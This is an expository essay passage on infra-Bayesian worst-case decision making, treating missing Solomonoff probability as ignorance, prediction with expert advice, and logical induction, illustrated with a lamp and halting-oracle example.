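A precise prior can force a reasoner to make claims about parts of the world it knows nothing about. Suppose an AI receives a stream of bits in which every even bit comes from a machine it understands and every odd bit records whether the aliens' lamp is green (1) or not (0). In fact, 60% of the even bits are 1s, and the lamp is green 10% of the time. The AI considers only two hypotheses. The first correctly gives each even bit a 60% chance of being 1, but gives the lamp a 50% chance of being green. The second gives each even bit a 50% chance of being 1 and the lamp a 30% chance of being green.

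The second hypothesis is wrong about both, but less wrong about the lamp. It gains an average of about 0.33 bits on the first hypothesis with every pair of bits, so after 100 pairs the AI typically favors it by about 10 billion to one. The AI then predicts the even bits badly, even though it started with a correct description of them. Kosoy described this kind of failure to Filan as a reason not to fill the gaps in a model with arbitrary probabilities.

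Kosoy and Alexander Appel developed infra-Bayesianism to deal with the problem. It draws on imprecise probability, which represents a belief as a set of distributions instead of a single one. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities*, this approach has a long history. In Kosoy and Appel's forum essay *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*, a hypothesis can be a partial description, such as "every other bit is a 0". It is represented by the set of all distributions that fit the description, whether or not a program can calculate them.

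The agent then chooses the policy with the best worst case. If C is the set and U is the agent's utility, or how much it values an outcome, it chooses the policy π that maximises:

min over P in C of E_P[U | π]

Appel and Kosoy call the imaginary opponent who picks the worst distribution "Murphy". In the lamp example, the AI can use the hypothesis "60% of the even bits are 1s, and the lamp can do anything". Suppose the AI must choose between a bet that pays 1 if the next even bit is 1 and one that pays 1.5 if the lamp next shows green.

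| Bet | Lamp never green | Lamp green half the time | Lamp always green | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even bit is 1, pays 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Lamp is green, pays 1.5 | 0 | 0.75 | 1.5 | 0 |

An agent that averages over every possible frequency of green values the second bet at 0.75 and takes it, but if the lamp is green 10% of the time, that bet is worth only 0.15. The infra-Bayesian agent takes the first bet and can expect at least 0.6 whatever the lamp does. More generally, if the true environment is anywhere in the set, the agent's expected utility is at least the worst-case value of its policy. An ordinary Bayesian guarantee would require the true environment to match something in the prior.

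The approach suits the box because an uncomputable world can have simple properties. One set could contain every world in which later discoveries about halting agree with the lamp, whatever colours the lamp shows. An agent can use that regularity without calculating the colours or believing that the box is an oracle. Appel and Kosoy also define priors over several such sets, with a counterpart of Bayes' rule.

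### Updating without changing the plan

An example from Appel and Kosoy shows that the updating rule has to track more than probabilities. Someone tosses a fair coin, and the agent sees the result and says "heads" or "tails". The agent doesn't know which of two environments it is in and has no probabilities for them. In COPY, it gets a reward of 1 for naming the side that came up and 0 otherwise. In REVERSE HEADS, it gets 0.5 if the coin lands tails, whatever it says. If the coin lands heads, it gets 1 for saying "tails" and 0 for saying "heads".

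Saying "tails" after tails can only help, so the open question is what to say after heads. The table shows the expected reward before the toss:

| Plan after heads | COPY | REVERSE HEADS | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Say "heads" | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Say "tails" | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 |

The better plan is to say "tails" in both cases. (Appel and Kosoy don't let the agent choose at random, which could do better still.) Suppose the coin lands heads. Heads was equally probable in both environments. If the agent looks only at rewards from this point on, each answer gets 1 in one environment and 0 in the other, so both answers have a worst case of 0. The agent is then indifferent between them and may abandon its best plan.

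To prevent this, the update also records the expected reward from the branch where the coin landed tails, which is 0.5 in COPY and 0.25 in REVERSE HEADS. Adding half of each reward after heads to these values gives the numbers in the table, so the agent still says "tails". However, the agent's updated state now depends on its goals and on what it would have done in events that never happened, which makes it harder to inspect than a list of probabilities.

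Worst-case choice also depends heavily on which worlds the set includes. An agent could treat the witch as an unmodelled part of the world that can do anything to the milk, and its guarantees about everything else would still hold. But if she can ruin everything whatever the agent does, every policy has the same worst case and the rule gives no advice. Here, too, the theory never has to settle whether her mind has parts. A mugger's threat can cause even more trouble, because if the set includes a world where refusing leads to disaster and none where paying does, the agent pays, however far-fetched the threat. A Bayesian could at least give that world a small probability.

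### Missing probability as ignorance

The Solomonoff prior can itself describe a set of distributions. Its probabilities may add up to less than 1 because some programs stop printing, and researchers disagree about what the missing part means. For a semimeasure ν over bits, the missing part after a string x is:

L(x) = ν(x) − ν(x0) − ν(x1)

Suppose ν gives x a probability of 0.5 and gives x0 and x1 0.2 each, so that 0.1 is missing. This is often interpreted as a probability of 0.1 that the sequence ends after x, which for an agent would mean death. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, argue that it is just as natural to treat the missing 0.1 as total ignorance about what comes next. Any share of it could belong to x0 and the rest to x1, so the probability that the next bit after x is 1 can be anything from 40% to 60%. They know of no strong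 argument that the missing probability usually matches a real chance of death.

The interpretation of missing probability can change what an agent should do. Wyeth and Hutter describe an environment with two actions. Action 1 always gives a reward of 1. Action 2 gives 2, but each time there is a one-half chance that no reward or observation arrives and the predictions stop. The reward at step t is multiplied by 2^-t. An agent that always takes action 1 gets a total of 1. If the missing probability means death, an agent that always takes action 2 expects 2/3, so action 1 is better.

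Now suppose the missing probability represents ignorance. Rewards in this environment are always 1 or 2, so even the worst continuation gives 1 at every step. This adds another 2/3, making action 2 worth at least 4/3, so the agent should choose it.

Wyeth and Hutter prove that the two interpretations give the same value when the lowest possible reward is 0, because the worst continuation then gives no reward, just as death does. The standard value formula for AIXI is therefore a worst-case value over a set of distributions. They also show that, under suitable conditions, a program can approximate the worst-case value ever more closely from below, which isn't true in general of the expected value under the death interpretation. But they warn that ignorance alone doesn't justify assuming the worst. A well-justified way to rescale the probabilities to add up to 1 might be better.

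Under this interpretation, the agent again treats the halting oracle as possible but has no particular reason to believe in it. Some programs never print anything, so some probability is missing from the start. One distribution in the set gives all of the missing probability to the lamp's true sequence of colours, even though no program can print that sequence. But other distributions give it to false sequences, and worst-case choice doesn't favour the true one.

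### Competing with predictors instead of believing them

A reasoner can also work without assuming that any of its hypotheses is true. Sterkenburg relates the regret bound to a field called prediction with expert advice, in which an "expert" is any method that produces predictions. The designer specifies a pool of predictors and their starting weights. The reasoner updates the weights by Bayes' rule, but a weight now measures how much the reasoner relies on a predictor. The regret bound holds even if all the predictors are wrong about the world.

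A new predictor can join at any time. Suppose that after 500 days someone adds one that trusts the aliens' lamp and gives it a weight of 2^-10. From then on, the reasoner can fall at most 10 bits behind the new predictor, and its bounds relative to the older predictors rise by only about 0.0014 bits. The new predictor gets no credit for the first 500 days. Open-minded Bayesians use the same rule to guard against hypotheses made to fit old data.

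It also makes Earman's shrinking shares less worrying. If the thousandth new hypothesis gets a weight of one in a million, the reasoner can fall at most about 20 bits behind it, which is a small loss over a long life. If each new hypothesis had instead received half of what remained in a fixed reserve, the thousandth would have a weight below 2^-1,000, and the limit would exceed 1,000 bits. How fast the shares shrink therefore matters more than whether they shrink.

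A pool of predictors treats the witch as a source of predictions, so it doesn't matter whether her mind has parts. The main drawback is that competing well at prediction doesn't guarantee good actions, as with the agent that gave up on a profitable lever.

### Bets on mathematics

Many questions about the box are mathematical, and standard Bayesian reasoning handles these poorly because it assumes the reasoner already knows every consequence of its beliefs. Demski and Garrabrant point out that no computable probability distribution can be consistent with all the consequences of a rich mathematical theory. So if a computable reasoner starts with a Bayesian prior over mathematics and updates on each new proof, none of its hypotheses is fully correct, and its beliefs can swing back and forth without settling.

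*Logical Induction* (2016), by Garrabrant and colleagues, replaces consistency with a weaker requirement about betting. It treats the reasoner's probabilities as prices in a market for mathematical claims, where a share in a claim pays 1 if the claim is true. The reasoner updates the prices every day, and the traders are all the programs that run reasonably fast. The requirement is that no trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. Garrabrant and colleagues constructed a computable method that meets it.

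Suppose the market receives the lamp's colours as they appear. One trader notices that programs marked red never stop within a million steps. Whenever the market prices the claim "this program stops within a million steps" above 10% for a red program, the trader sells a share. Anyone can settle the claim by running the program for a million steps. If the lamp is always right, the trader gains at least 0.1 on every sale. The price can't stay above 10% for red programs forever, because the trader's profits would grow without limit. So the reasoner learns to use the lamp without first having to believe that it solves the halting problem.

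Garrabrant and colleagues also prove that the method keeps a claim's probability above zero in the limit unless the reasoner's axioms refute the claim. This includes broader claims such as "this box is right about every program" and "the witch's mind has no parts", if the reasoner's language can express them. But a claim's probability won't necessarily rise if the claim is true. Evidence may never settle the claim about the witch, since Carrier's two souls behave alike.

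Demski and Garrabrant describe logical induction as an early attempt at a counterpart of Solomonoff induction that includes uncertainty about mathematics. Its guarantees are about long-run behavior, and it is far too slow to use. An AI that had to decide this year whether to let people buy the boxes could not wait for logical induction's probabilities to settle.
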